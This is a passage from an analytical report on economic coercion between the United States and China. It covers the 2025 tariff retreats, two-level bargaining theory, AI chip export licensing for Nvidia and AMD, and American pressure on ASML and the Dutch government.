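American consumer prices had hardly moved by the time of the Geneva talks. Inflation was 2.3 percent in April 2025, so officials were reacting to warnings about prices and shortages, not to actual price rises. Prices probably mattered more that November, when Trump exempted coffee, beef, bananas and other foods from some of his tariffs, but those exemptions applied to many countries and did little for China.

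The Supreme Court's ruling came months after both retreats. Lower courts had ruled against the emergency tariffs in late May and August 2025, after Geneva but before Busan, and the Supreme Court was due to hear the case six days after Busan. The prospect of losing in court may have made Trump's threat of a 100 percent tariff less believable, but it cannot explain why American officials were so anxious about magnets.

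Richard Baldwin's account therefore fits the timing best, though it combines two explanations. In May 2025 the United States was mostly suffering from its own tariffs, and from June onwards China's control of rare earths mattered more.

### Dependence or impatience

Bessent's rule failed. China sold the United States five times as much as it bought by his count, or three times as much by the customs figures, yet it did not give way first. Materials worth a few hundred million dollars mattered more in the later talks than hundreds of billions in other trade. But Posen's broader claim, that the side losing sales has the advantage over the side losing goods, does not hold for every product. When China stopped buying American soybeans, it turned to Brazil, and American farmers lost their largest foreign customer. China was the side losing goods, but it had the advantage because it could replace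 its supplier.

The effect of American dependence is harder to separate from that of impatience. Richard Baldwin says that China won because it could stand the pain for longer than Trump could. In Rubinstein's model, impatience alone weakens a side, so a less dependent but equally impatient United States might also have backed down. This dispute alone can't separate the two effects, because that would require comparing it with a similar one in which the dependent side was in no hurry.

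China's demands were also easy to meet. It mostly wanted the United States to lower a tariff or suspend a rule, much like the demands in Section 301 cases about border barriers, which often succeeded. The dispute therefore provides little evidence about whether China could have used its control of magnet supplies to change how American companies design or test their products.

China's advantage may also shrink, though probably slowly. In July 2025 the US Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the only large rare-earth mine in the United States, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. An industry executive quoted by Richard Baldwin expects a full supply chain without China to take 10 to 15 years. Japan has been trying to rely less on China since 2010, when China held back rare-earth shipments during a dispute over islands. More than a decade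 later, it still bought about 60 percent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90 percent.

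## How domestic businesses strengthen or block a government's threat

A threat usually helps some businesses and hurts others, both in the country that makes it and in the country that receives it. The bargaining examples so far have left this out by treating each country as a single party with one set of gains and losses. In April 2025, for example, the heads of American retail chains warned of empty shelves, and the Chinese government could hear those warnings as easily as the White House could.

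### Two-level games

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares a national leader to someone playing at two tables at once, one with foreign leaders and the other with legislators, government agencies and interest groups. Putnam calls the set of deals that a country's domestic groups would approve its win-set. Approval can be informal, so a trade union that refuses to cooperate with an austerity programme can defeat a deal as surely as a parliament can.

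Two governments can agree only if their win-sets overlap, so large win-sets make a deal more likely. A small win-set can still help the negotiator who has it. Suppose A and B are dividing 100. A's legislature will approve any deal that gives A at least 40, and B's will approve any that gives B at least 30, so A can end up with anything from 40 to 70. If A's legislature insists on 60, A will get between 60 and 70. But if it insists on 75, no deal would pass both legislatures.

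Putnam credits this idea to Schelling. For example, American negotiators in the Panama Canal talks kept reminding the Panamanians that at least 67 senators had to accept the treaty.

A small win-set also makes promises less reliable. Putnam calls it involuntary defection when a leader makes a sincere promise and then can't get it approved at home. Prime Minister Sato of Japan, for example, made President Nixon a promise about textiles but could not deliver it. This unreliability also weakens threats, because the target has to believe the promise that complying will prevent the punishment.

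Pressure from abroad can also change which deals a country will approve. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1 percent of its national product, Japan agreed to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States agreed to stop holding down domestic oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. American negotiators sometimes invited foreign counterparts to press the United States harder over oil.

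In Japan, the trade ministry and many businesses wanted more stimulus, but the finance ministry opposed it. One finance official attributed the result 70 percent to foreign pressure and 30 percent to internal politics, while a trade official guessed half and half. Putnam thinks neither would have been enough alone, though he admits it is hard to show what would have happened without the summit.

### Japanese supporters of American demands

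The political scientist Leonard Schoppa extended this idea in *Two-Level Games and Bargaining Outcomes* (1993). He studied the Structural Impediments Initiative of 1989–90, in which the United States pressed Japan to change domestic policies that American officials blamed for the trade deficit. The demands covered five areas, and Japan's response varied widely among them.

| American demand | Support within Japan | Result |
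|---|---|---|
| More public investment | Construction companies, spending ministries, many politicians | Japan promised 430 trillion yen over ten years |
| Fewer limits on large shops | Retail chains and consumers | Japan cut the wait for approval, which could last years, to 18 months |
| Land reform | Voters angry about house prices, though landowners objected | Partial reform |
| Stronger action against cartels | Few organised supporters | Higher fines, but limited change |
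| Looser ties within business groups | Almost none, and big business objected | Very little |

The United States and Japan negotiated over all five demands at the same time, so Japan's dependence on the American market can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. Schoppa argues that American pressure worked where it could bring new supporters into a Japanese debate or offer a solution to something the Japanese already saw as a problem. For example, small shopkeepers had dominated policy on large shops until American demands made it a national issue and drew in consumers.

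Some of these reforms might have come later without the American demands, which would then have achieved less than the table suggests. A policy's supporters are also easier to identify after the policy is adopted. But American officials cared a great deal about the issue of business groups, so their failure on it is hard to explain without domestic politics.

### Zeng's argument about trade structure

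In *Trade Threats, Trade Wars* (2004), Zeng asks why the United States won more concessions from some trading partners than from others. She looks at businesses in the country making the threat and argues that the outcome depends on whether the two economies compete or complement each other.

In the 1980s, the United States and Japan both made cars, machinery and computer chips, so they competed with each other. American exporters that could not sell in Japan wanted their government to threaten tariffs. American companies that competed with Japanese imports wanted the same thing, because a tariff would protect them even if Japan refused to open its market. Japan therefore had good reason to think the United States would carry out the threat.

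American trade with China in the 1990s was mostly complementary. China sold toys, shoes and other goods that the United States made little of, so few American producers would gain from a tariff. Importers, retailers and manufacturers that used Chinese parts would lose, and companies that sold to China feared retaliation. Opposition from these businesses made American threats harder to believe.

In one dispute Zeng studied, American chipmakers wanted both access to Japan's market and protection from cheap Japanese memory chips. Japan signed an agreement in 1986, but the United States decided that Japan was not keeping to it and put 100 percent tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese goods in 1987. The tariffs covered computers, televisions and power tools, but not chips, which American computer makers needed. By the end of 1992, foreign companies had reached the 20 percent share of Japan's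 chip market that the United States wanted.

She contrasts this with the dispute over China's most-favoured-nation status, which gave Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries. In 1993 President Clinton said he would renew the status the following year only if China made progress on human rights. American businesses lobbied hard for renewal. China met few of the conditions, but in May 1994 Clinton renewed the status and dropped the link to human rights.

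Zeng uses the same argument to explain why the United States did not retaliate more often against authoritarian countries than against other democracies. America's democratic trading partners tended to be rich countries that made similar goods, so more American companies wanted retaliation against them. American disputes with China over intellectual property in 1995 and 1996 nearly led to large tariffs, but both ended in last-minute agreements.

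### Does trade structure predict more than dependence?

Zeng also tested her argument statistically on Section 301 cases and found that American threats worked better against countries that competed with the United States in trade. Studies of those cases disagree about whether dependence made targets concede. It is hard to tell whether trade structure is a better predictor, because the rich democracies that competed with the United States were mostly also its allies. By Drezner's argument, allies should concede more whatever they trade.

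Canada doesn't fit the argument well. It competed with the United States in timber and beer, and Zeng's theory correctly predicts that disputes over these goods could lead to retaliation. But Canada did not give in, even though American producers were united behind the threats. A credible threat can therefore fail if the target would rather accept retaliation than concede.

Duchesne (1997) ran a broader test in *International Bilateral Trade and Investment Negotiations*, using 75 Section 301 cases. He sorted the outcomes into four levels, from failure, as in a dispute over European subsidies for barley exports, to full success, as with Taiwan's duties on household appliances. He then tested dependence and trade structure alongside domestic factors such as the president's approval rating, and found that a combination of all these explained outcomes best. That is plausible, but a model with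 many factors will usually fit 75 cases better than a model with one, even if some of the factors matter little.

The two explanations also overlap. When two economies complement each other, the country threatening a tariff can't easily replace the goods it would tax. This makes it more dependent on the trade, and the importers who lobby against the tariff are the ones who would bear the cost of it. The 2025 trade war fits both explanations, since American shops had no other source for many Chinese goods and their owners complained loudly.

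Zeng adds that losses affect policy only when somebody organises to complain about them. Her theory mainly concerns whether a government will carry out a threat, while the target's dependence determines how much the threat would hurt. Section 301 cases don't convincingly show that either is the better predictor.

### Votes and farm payments in the 2018–2019 tariff war

Ridley and Devadoss (2024), in *Determinants of Policy Responses in the US–China Tit-for-Tat Trade War*, model how a government weighs organised industries against the country as a whole. Their American government tries to maximise

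G = the sum of C<sub>i</sub> over all organised industries i + aW,

where C<sub>i</sub> is the electoral support that industry i provides, in votes or money, W is national welfare, and a is the weight the government gives to national welfare. The Chinese government in the model receives no such support but gives extra weight to the profits of favoured industries, such as those with many state-owned companies.

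This formula helps explain when B should believe a costly threat. In the earlier example, A would lose 10 by stopping its trade with B, so B could doubt that A would do it. If a is 0.3, A's government counts that loss as only 3. If companies that compete with B's goods offer support worth 4 for going ahead, the government gains 1 by carrying out the threat, and B should believe it. But if importers would also withdraw support worth 2, the government would lose 1, and B could doubt the threat again.

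In July 2018 the United States put 25 percent tariffs on 818 types of Chinese goods. China immediately put the same tariff on 545 types of American goods, at first mainly farm products, many of them from politically important Midwestern states. Ridley and Devadoss found that where the affected products were made, how much the voters there mattered in elections, and economic factors such as the trade balance all helped explain American tariffs and payments to farmers. China's tariffs were consistent with giving more protection to large industries with extensive state ownership.

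China's choice of targets gave farmers a reason to oppose the trade war. The American government then paid them about $28 billion, which more than covered their losses, according to a study that Ridley and Devadoss cite. A government with enough money can therefore keep a threat credible by compensating the people who would otherwise lobby against it. These results explain which products the two governments chose and whom they compensated, but not which government was more willing to give way.

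### Who wants the United States to withhold chips

A threat to withhold exports divides businesses differently from a tariff threat, because the exporter loses the most. For American AI chips, that exporter is mainly Nvidia. Its chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, campaigned against export controls in public and in repeated meetings with President Trump. Huang argued that the controls would give the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, and that the United States was better off if Chinese developers kept using American technology.

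The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed Nvidia's argument in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It called Huawei's newer 910D chip a step backward from the 910C, and said that controls on memory and chipmaking equipment prevented Chinese companies from making advanced chips in large numbers. If the committee was right, China still had few substitutes in late 2025, and American chips gave the United States more leverage than Nvidia implied.

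Companies that compete with Chinese buyers, for customers or for the chips themselves, have the most to gain from withholding chips. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has long supported tighter export controls. In January 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This position put Anthropic at odds with Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and had agreed two months earlier to invest up to $10 billion in it.

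In 2025, Amazon and Microsoft backed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer their scarcest chips to American customers before selling them to China. Nvidia lobbied against it, and Congress left it out of that year's defence bill. AI developers were divided, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in August 2025 that he doubted export controls would work.

Companies that gain from a ban make the threat to impose one more believable, but they have a reason to oppose lifting it. Likewise, many of the import-competing companies Zeng describes would rather have the tariff than the concession. Such opposition would weaken any promise to keep supplying Chinese developers that met a safety requirement. Anthropic wanted the chips withheld, and Nvidia wanted to sell them with as few restrictions as possible. Neither was lobbying for sales that depended on how Chinese developers tested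 their models.

### The H20 ban and the revenue shares

Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the export limits that the United States set in 2023. In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export it to China, which in practice stopped sales there, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge. In July, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, the company announced that the government had promised to grant the licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the reversal was part of the deal with China over rare-earth magnets.

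In August 2025 Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips in China. Trump said he had first asked for 20 percent. This was close to what Wagner's argument predicts, since the government could stop the sales and chose to take money for allowing them. There was soon little revenue to share, because the Chinese government discouraged its companies from buying the H20. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth in the quarter that ended in October.

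On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, roughly six times as powerful as the H20, and that the US government would receive 25 percent. Because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports, officials arranged to collect the money as a tariff when chips made in Taiwan passed through the United States on their way to China. The other terms listed by Forkast included a cap on sales to China at half the US volume and a ban on military use, but none concerned the safety of the models buyers would train.

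A revenue share also gives the government a financial reason to keep approving sales. Forkast reports that Chinese companies ordered more than two million H200s in early 2026, at about $27,000 each. The government's share of those orders would have been more than $13 billion.

### The licensing data of November 2026

Congress objected to the H200 decision. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI Overwatch Act, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The bill would give two congressional committees 30 days to review chip licences and possibly block them. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, opposed the bill, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026).

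By Putnam's reasoning, such a law might have helped Trump in talks with Xi, because he could have said that Congress would never approve the chips China wanted. It would also have made any promise to supply chips less reliable.

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the export-control law to publish the licensing records. According to the committee's announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and the Commerce Department approved more than 879,000. That is about a quarter of what the companies requested. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number. At $27,000 each, the approved chips would have cost about $24 billion, and the government's share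 would have been about $6 billion.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* breaks down some of the approvals the Commerce Department granted between December 2025 and May 2026. They included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD, together 31 percent of the total. Mast stressed that the Pentagon lists such buyers as Chinese military companies, but only Tencent, whose share was 17 percent, was on the list when Commerce approved the sales. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in June 2026.

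Few of these chips seem to have reached China. The records mark entries as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In July a Commerce official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia has since said it has stopped shipping H200s to China. The records are good evidence of what the American government was willing to allow, but not of how much computing power Chinese developers gained.

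### The dispute between Treasury and Commerce

The administration was also divided over enforcement, mainly over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought more than $4 billion worth of Nvidia chips. American officials suspected Megaspeed of illegally sending chips to China, which it has denied. The Commerce Department could have put the company on the Entity List, its export blacklist.

On 13 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on television that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had favoured this policy for months. Lotz (2026), in *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick*, quotes him as adding that "Commerce has the pen". In Putnam's terms, Commerce was refusing to approve a policy that four other agencies supported.

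Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, had reported two days earlier that Bessent confronted Lutnick about Megaspeed at a White House meeting. The Commerce Department denied that the conversation took place. Curi and Caputo's sources said Lutnick had resisted action against Megaspeed for a year because he feared it would escalate the trade war with China.

### Lobbying or diplomacy

Nvidia wanted to sell more chips, and for most of this period Trump wanted better relations with China. Many of his decisions therefore served both aims. The table compares the main decisions with Nvidia's interests and with US-China relations at the time.

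| Date | American decision | Did it suit Nvidia? | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Required licences for the H20 | No | Tariffs rising rapidly |
| July 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again | Yes | Improving after the London talks |
| August 2025 | Took 15% of revenue | Partly, since it could sell again | Tariff truce |
| December 2025 | Allowed H200 sales for 25% | Yes | Truce after the Busan meeting |
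| June 2026 | Blocked sales to Chinese companies' units abroad | No | Weeks after Trump's visit to Beijing |
| November 2026 | Tightened chip controls again | No | Days before the Shenzhen meeting |

Diplomacy fits the first four decisions better than lobbying does, because Nvidia had opposed the H20 ban and could not prevent it. Neither explains the last two decisions, since by then members of both parties in Congress were demanding tighter controls. The House Select Committee on China (2026) welcomed the June decision as closing a loophole.

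Decisions on which Nvidia and China wanted different things are better evidence of which one influenced the US government. Curi and Caputo found that the Commerce Department had added no companies to the Entity List in more than a year. The list covers many industries in which Nvidia has no interest, so Nvidia's lobbying is unlikely to explain such a broad halt. The United States also decided at Busan to suspend its rule on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, which suited China far more obviously than Nvidia.

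The H200 decision is harder to explain as diplomacy. The Chinese government had been steering its companies away from the H20, and press reports in January 2026 said it was telling them to buy the H200 only when necessary, although Trump said Xi had responded positively. If the American government had wanted to please China, it could have offered something China valued more. Nvidia had lobbied for such sales all year, and the American government expected a quarter of the proceeds.

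Nvidia's influence had limits, though. The company also wanted to sell China a version of its newer Blackwell chips, but according to the *Wall Street Journal*, senior officials including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio persuaded Trump not to offer them at Busan.

The evidence about Megaspeed mostly suggests that the delay was for diplomatic reasons. Hindustan Times' *Trump addresses Bessent-Lutnick rift amid Nvidia-China chip row* reports that Trump defended Lutnick by saying that without the delay "you could have a blow-up with China". Trump's statement alone is weak evidence, because a president can admit to diplomatic motives more easily than to doing a company a favour. But the officials who criticised Lutnick anonymously gave the same reason, and they had no obvious motive to make him look better.

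The *New York Times* reported that Kessler had stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened. A person familiar with the investigation denied this in *Bessent blames Lutnick's Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chip exports* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

Diplomacy therefore probably explains most of the weak enforcement, while Nvidia's lobbying and the prospect of revenue better explain the H200 sales. Diplomacy and lobbying also reinforced each other in the way Schoppa described. When China pressed for looser controls, a powerful American company wanted them too, much as Japanese retailers supported American negotiators' demands in 1990.

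More evidence may come from Congress. Democrats have told Lutnick to preserve his department's records and communications about chip licences. He has agreed to testify before the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December 2026, according to Financial Express' *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*.

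## Pressure on ASML and the Dutch government

Nvidia is an American company, so the US government can stop its exports by refusing a licence. ASML is Dutch, and no other company makes the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced chips. Even so, in the two years after November 2022, two successive Dutch governments accepted most of the American demands about ASML's customers. If controlling a chokepoint protects a country from pressure, the Netherlands should have been able to refuse them. *Challenges to Chokepoints* (Dylan, 2026), a study of the negotiations, quotes the Dutch trade minister making this argument in November 2022. She said the United States could not simply impose changes, "because the Americans need us too".

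### From EUV to older machines

American pressure on ASML began with its EUV machines. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to sell one to a Chinese customer, reportedly the chipmaker SMIC. American export law generally covered a foreign-made machine like this only if American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value. *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* (Alper, Sterling and Nellis, 2020) reports that the Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it fell below that threshold.

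American officials therefore had to persuade the Dutch. In June 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to block the sale. The licence expired unused at the end of that month, and in July the White House gave Rutte an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China getting the machine. The Dutch government did not renew the licence, and ASML never shipped the $150 million machine.

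The later dispute was about immersion machines, which shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a layer of water. They suit less advanced chips, but a factory can print finer patterns with them, at greater cost, by exposing the same layer of the chip several times. ASML dominates this market too, and its only competitor is Nikon of Japan. The table lists the main steps in the dispute, mostly from Dylan's account.

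| Date | United States | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts exports of 11 types of American chipmaking equipment and asks allies to follow | |
| January 2023 | Biden raises immersion machines with Rutte | Agrees in an unpublished deal to limit sales to China |
| June 2023 | | Publishes a licensing rule for ASML's best immersion machines, in force from September |
| October 2023 | Claims authority over two older ASML models, the 1970i and 1980i, when they are meant for advanced chip plants | |
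| January 2024 | | Revokes licences that had let ASML keep shipping newer models |
| September 2024 | | Requires Dutch licences for the older models as well |
| December 2024 | Applies the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking equipment | |

In October 2023 the United States cut the 25 percent threshold, which had been an obstacle with the EUV machine, to zero for the two older models, so any American part was enough to bring them under US export controls. Dutch members of parliament asked how this affected their country's sovereignty, and ASML struggled to get licences in both countries, according to tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*. The Dutch rule of September 2024 copied the relevant American wording and returned licensing to the Dutch government. ASML called this a technical change that would not affect its financial outlook (The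 Jordan Times' *Dutch match US export curbs on semiconductor machines*).

The controls had cost ASML little by then because Chinese chipmakers bought machines early. China's share of ASML's sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to 29 percent in 2023, and in 2024 China accounted for 70 percent of its sales of immersion machines. It was easier for the Dutch government to agree to the controls because they would reduce ASML's future sales more than its current ones.

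### American parts in a Dutch machine

ASML could not build an EUV machine without the United States. Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, makes the light source, and another subsidiary, in San Jose, makes tools for finding defects. ASML's largest research site outside Europe is in Connecticut. The machines also contain chips that American companies design with American software.

ASML's right to make EUV machines came from an American research programme, which Intel and other companies funded after Congress cut government spending on EUV in 1996. ASML was allowed to join partly because tensions with Japan kept out Nikon and Canon, and it still makes the machines under a licence from the US Department of Energy.

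The foreign direct product rule lets the United States turn this dependence into a counter-threat. The 25 percent test counted the value of American parts in a machine, but the newer rule depends on how the machine and its parts were made, so a single chip produced with American technology can bring the whole machine under American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) applied the rule to chipmaking equipment. It exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but covered ASML machines shipped from other countries.

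Suppose the sales that the United States wants to stop are worth 10 to the Netherlands, and deciding on its own licences is worth another 2. If only Dutch law applies, the Dutch government keeps all 12 by refusing. If the United States can impose the ban itself, the Dutch government loses all 12 by refusing but only 10 by agreeing, so it does better to agree even if it gets nothing in return. It faced roughly this second choice over the older machines in 2024.

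The Dutch could retaliate by withholding EUV machines, or the engineers who maintain them, from Intel and from the plants that make Nvidia's chips. This would do enormous harm to the United States but also badly damage ASML's business. The United States could respond by stopping the supply of light sources, and then put pressure on Dutch banks or reconsider its military commitments. Dylan concludes that the United States has escalation dominance, and that a Dutch cut-off would mean "mutually assured destruction at best".

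The last American steps in that escalation are not very believable either, because cutting off light sources would stop ASML from supplying the machines that America's own chip companies need. The foreign direct product rule is a more credible threat because it stops only the sales to China, and so harms the United States far less.

### What former officials said

Dylan spent a few weeks researching the negotiations and interviewing senior former officials of both governments, then sorted their answers to some of the questions. The interviews supported the view that, without American pressure, the Netherlands would not have restricted immersion machines when it did. A former American official said the Dutch acted "because the United States was forcing them to".

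The first piece of evidence that ASML gave the Dutch some leverage is that the United States restricted its own companies before asking for Dutch help. The October 2022 controls hurt American equipment makers, Lam Research most of all. They also addressed a Dutch complaint that American deposition and etching machines were helping Chinese factories make up for their lack of EUV. Alan Estevez, the US official in charge of export controls, publicly called the measures a "down payment".

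But the United States would not have imposed those controls unless it expected them to slow Chinese chipmaking, so they were probably not much of a concession.

The restrictions also took time to take effect. The deal was reached in January 2023, but the Dutch rule didn't take effect until September, and licences let ASML ship restricted machines until January 2024. ASML reportedly sent 21 DUV machines to China in October 2023 and 16 in November.

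Dylan discounts the delay because the two governments had agreed the timetable in advance. That is a weak reason, since the Dutch could have bargained for a slow timetable. The American reaction to the shipments is better evidence against Dutch leverage. Once American officials learned how much ASML was sending, they objected, and the Dutch government revoked licences. A former American official recalled that the commitment had somehow been "garbled or misunderstood".

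The Dutch side was not united either. Officials from both countries said that the Dutch government and ASML had often worked closely, sometimes negotiating jointly. Yet the size of ASML's shipments to China surprised the government, and Rutte reportedly reprimanded the company's chief executive. The government was badly placed to bargain over these sales without knowing how large they were.

Former American officials described the foreign direct product rule as easy to impose, and one called it a "pistol on the table". Several regretted not having moved faster. They held back mainly because President Biden had promised to rebuild alliances. Some also feared that foreign companies would redesign their products without American parts, which would weaken American leverage later. None of the officials cited fear of Dutch retaliation.

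That is the study's most striking result, but it can't show that ASML was no help to the Dutch in the negotiations. The Dutch seem never to have threatened retaliation, so American officials had little reason to weigh it. Those officials may also find it more flattering to remember acting out of loyalty to allies than out of caution. And they valued Dutch cooperation partly because the Netherlands had ASML, whose importance officials on both sides recognised. ASML got the Dutch a patient negotiation and perhaps some extra months of sales, but it didn't give them the power to refuse.

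The study has other limits. It previews a forthcoming paper, relies on a small group of people recalling events they took part in, and covers only one pair of allies. A country that did not depend on the United States for its defence might have frightened the same officials more.

### Three conditions for leverage

Dylan draws three conditions from the case. A middle power must control something that the leading power cannot easily replace. Cutting off access to it must harm the leading power more than the middle power. The middle power must also be able to withstand escalation for long enough, whether in the same industry or in others such as finance and defence.

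The Netherlands meets the first condition, probably fails the second and clearly fails the third. China's control of rare earths in 2025 met all three, at least for a while, and won it relief from the highest tariffs. Both cases fit the conditions, though two cases are too few to prove them right.

The second condition is stricter than bargaining theory requires. In the earlier example, trade gives A and B 50 each. Suppose A is the more dependent side, able to earn only 10 elsewhere while B could earn 40. A can still get a law worth 12 to it if the law leaves B only 2 worse off, because the product of the two sides' gains rises from 400 to 416. A weaker party can therefore win small concessions that the stronger party hardly minds making, and a few months' delay may have been one of them.

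The third condition applies to more than the company that holds the chokepoint. *How AI Chips Became a Tool of Global Power* (2025), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, argues that supporting companies like ASML will give the European Union bargaining power with the United States. The EU could bear more American retaliation than the Netherlands could alone, but its members would first have to agree to share the cost.

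### Pressing the company or its government

The United States has also pressed ASML directly. Capital Brief's *US pressured chip equipment provider to halt China exports* reports that ASML cancelled some shipments to China at the request of American officials, weeks before the licences were due to end in January 2024. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later asked ASML's leaders whether an EUV machine could have reached China, and met them in April 2026. TechSpot reports that ASML then circulated a document accounting for 314 machines in use and 26 retired, none in China. American officials offered no proof that any machine was there.

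*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) opens with the example of ASML and models when a powerful country should press foreign companies and when it should press their government. The model has a small country with two industries. One cannot work without an American input. The other uses that input alongside Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's, which becomes more useful as more firms adopt it. The United States wants the second industry to drop the Chinese equipment. It can threaten to withhold its input from each firm that refuses, or from the whole country if the government refuses.

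Suppose the firms in the second industry together earn 35 from the American input and 50 from the Chinese equipment, but the equipment would be worth only 30 to them if most of them stopped using it. The United States makes its demand to each firm separately. A firm that expects the others to comply gives up its share of the 30 to keep its share of the 35. When all the firms do this, they together lose 50 to protect 35, because each ignores how its own compliance affects the others. Their government would count the whole loss, and would refuse unless the other industry also earned at least 15 from the American input.

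The tactic works only if firms expect each other to give in. A firm that expected the others to refuse would compare 50 with 35 and refuse too, so the tactic would fail if an industry association could organise a joint refusal.

Suppose the American input is worth only 15 to the firms with Chinese equipment but 40 to the other industry. By pressing the firms directly, the United States could get them to drop only half of the equipment. It has plenty of power over the other industry, but that industry has no Chinese equipment to drop. The government, however, would lose 55 across both industries by refusing, so it would rather order its firms to give up all the equipment, at a cost of 50. Clayton and colleagues use the term "slack sharing" for this case, in which the government accepts a change in one industry to avoid a loss in another.

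By pressing the government, the United States gives up the chance to charge the other industry up to 40. With these numbers, it would press the government only if full use of the Chinese equipment harmed it by more than 70. In the model, pressing governments is generally better when the harm is large or the power lies in the wrong industry, while pressing firms is better when the equipment depends heavily on others using it.

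ASML fits the government case better. It is one large company and can see how its decisions affect the market, so the United States could not play it off against many similar Dutch firms. The Dutch government can also forbid ASML's exports by law, which is why Washington turned to that government after the audit of the EUV machine. But there is little sign that the Biden administration used pressure in one industry to get a change in another. Its main threat, the foreign direct product rule, concerned ASML's own sales.

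Clayton and colleagues mention a reverse case, which fits the suppliers of chipmaking machines. If selling to China becomes more attractive as other firms stop, each firm that complies makes the next one more reluctant to comply. When ASML stops selling to a Chinese chipmaker, Nikon can charge that customer more, so it has a stronger reason to keep selling. That helps explain why the United States wanted Japan and the Netherlands to act together.

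The model assumes that the target has nothing to withhold in return, that the powerful country loses nothing by cutting the target off, and that a government stays passive while foreigners coerce its firms. It can therefore explain whom the United States would press, but not whether holding a chokepoint helps a target resist, which is the question that matters most to the Dutch.

### The MATCH Act

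American demands have moved from the sale of chipmaking machines to their maintenance. By April 2024, the Biden administration was urging the Dutch to stop some of the repairs and adjustments that ASML's engineers make to machines Chinese factories already own (Fortune, 2024). In April 2026, senators of both parties introduced the MATCH Act. According to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026), the act would give allies 150 days, and possibly 90 more, to adopt controls comparable to America's. If they did not, and further delay would seriously harm American security, the Commerce Department would itself have to restrict their companies' equipment. It would also have to refuse most licences for repairs and software updates at designated Chinese plants.

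The bill would remove much of the discretion that had protected the Dutch. Former officials told Dylan that they held back because the president valued allies, and a legal deadline would leave a future president less room to hold back. This resembles a tactic Schelling described, in which a government makes its threat believable by giving up the power to withdraw it.

The Dutch government has rejected the bill as a breach of its sovereignty and says it prefers to judge licences case by case. Its other reported objections concern ASML's income and the risk of speeding up Chinese competitors. On 25 November 2026 Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing that his government was trying to stop the bill from passing. A spokeswoman for one of the bill's sponsors expected Congress to include it in the annual defence bill. In its reported objections, the Dutch government does not threaten to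 withhold EUV machines, even though far more is now at stake than in 2023.

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, has warned that a full ban on servicing could cut revenue by 14 to 15 percent and operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the whole bill could put up to $9 billion in sales at risk. But ASML is becoming less dependent on China, which it expects to provide about 20 percent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 percent in 2025.

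The Trump administration had taken no formal position on the bill by the middle of the year. TechSpot reports that American diplomats had suggested a broader trade deal with the EU could reduce the bill's momentum. If they did, the administration was treating a security requirement as something it might exchange for better terms of trade, much as one would expect from Wagner's argument. The Dutch might then escape the bill because Europe had made trade concessions, rather than because of ASML.

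The Netherlands also has to consider Chinese retaliation, which it has already faced in the Nexperia dispute. Dylan suggests that direct American control can be convenient for the Dutch, because they can tell China they had no choice.

### China's own lithography machines

China has begun to make immersion machines itself. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) identifies the producer as the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna, which reportedly plans to build about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The combined total is smaller than the number ASML reportedly shipped to China in October and November 2023. The Chinese machines also need more testing and remain far behind ASML's models.

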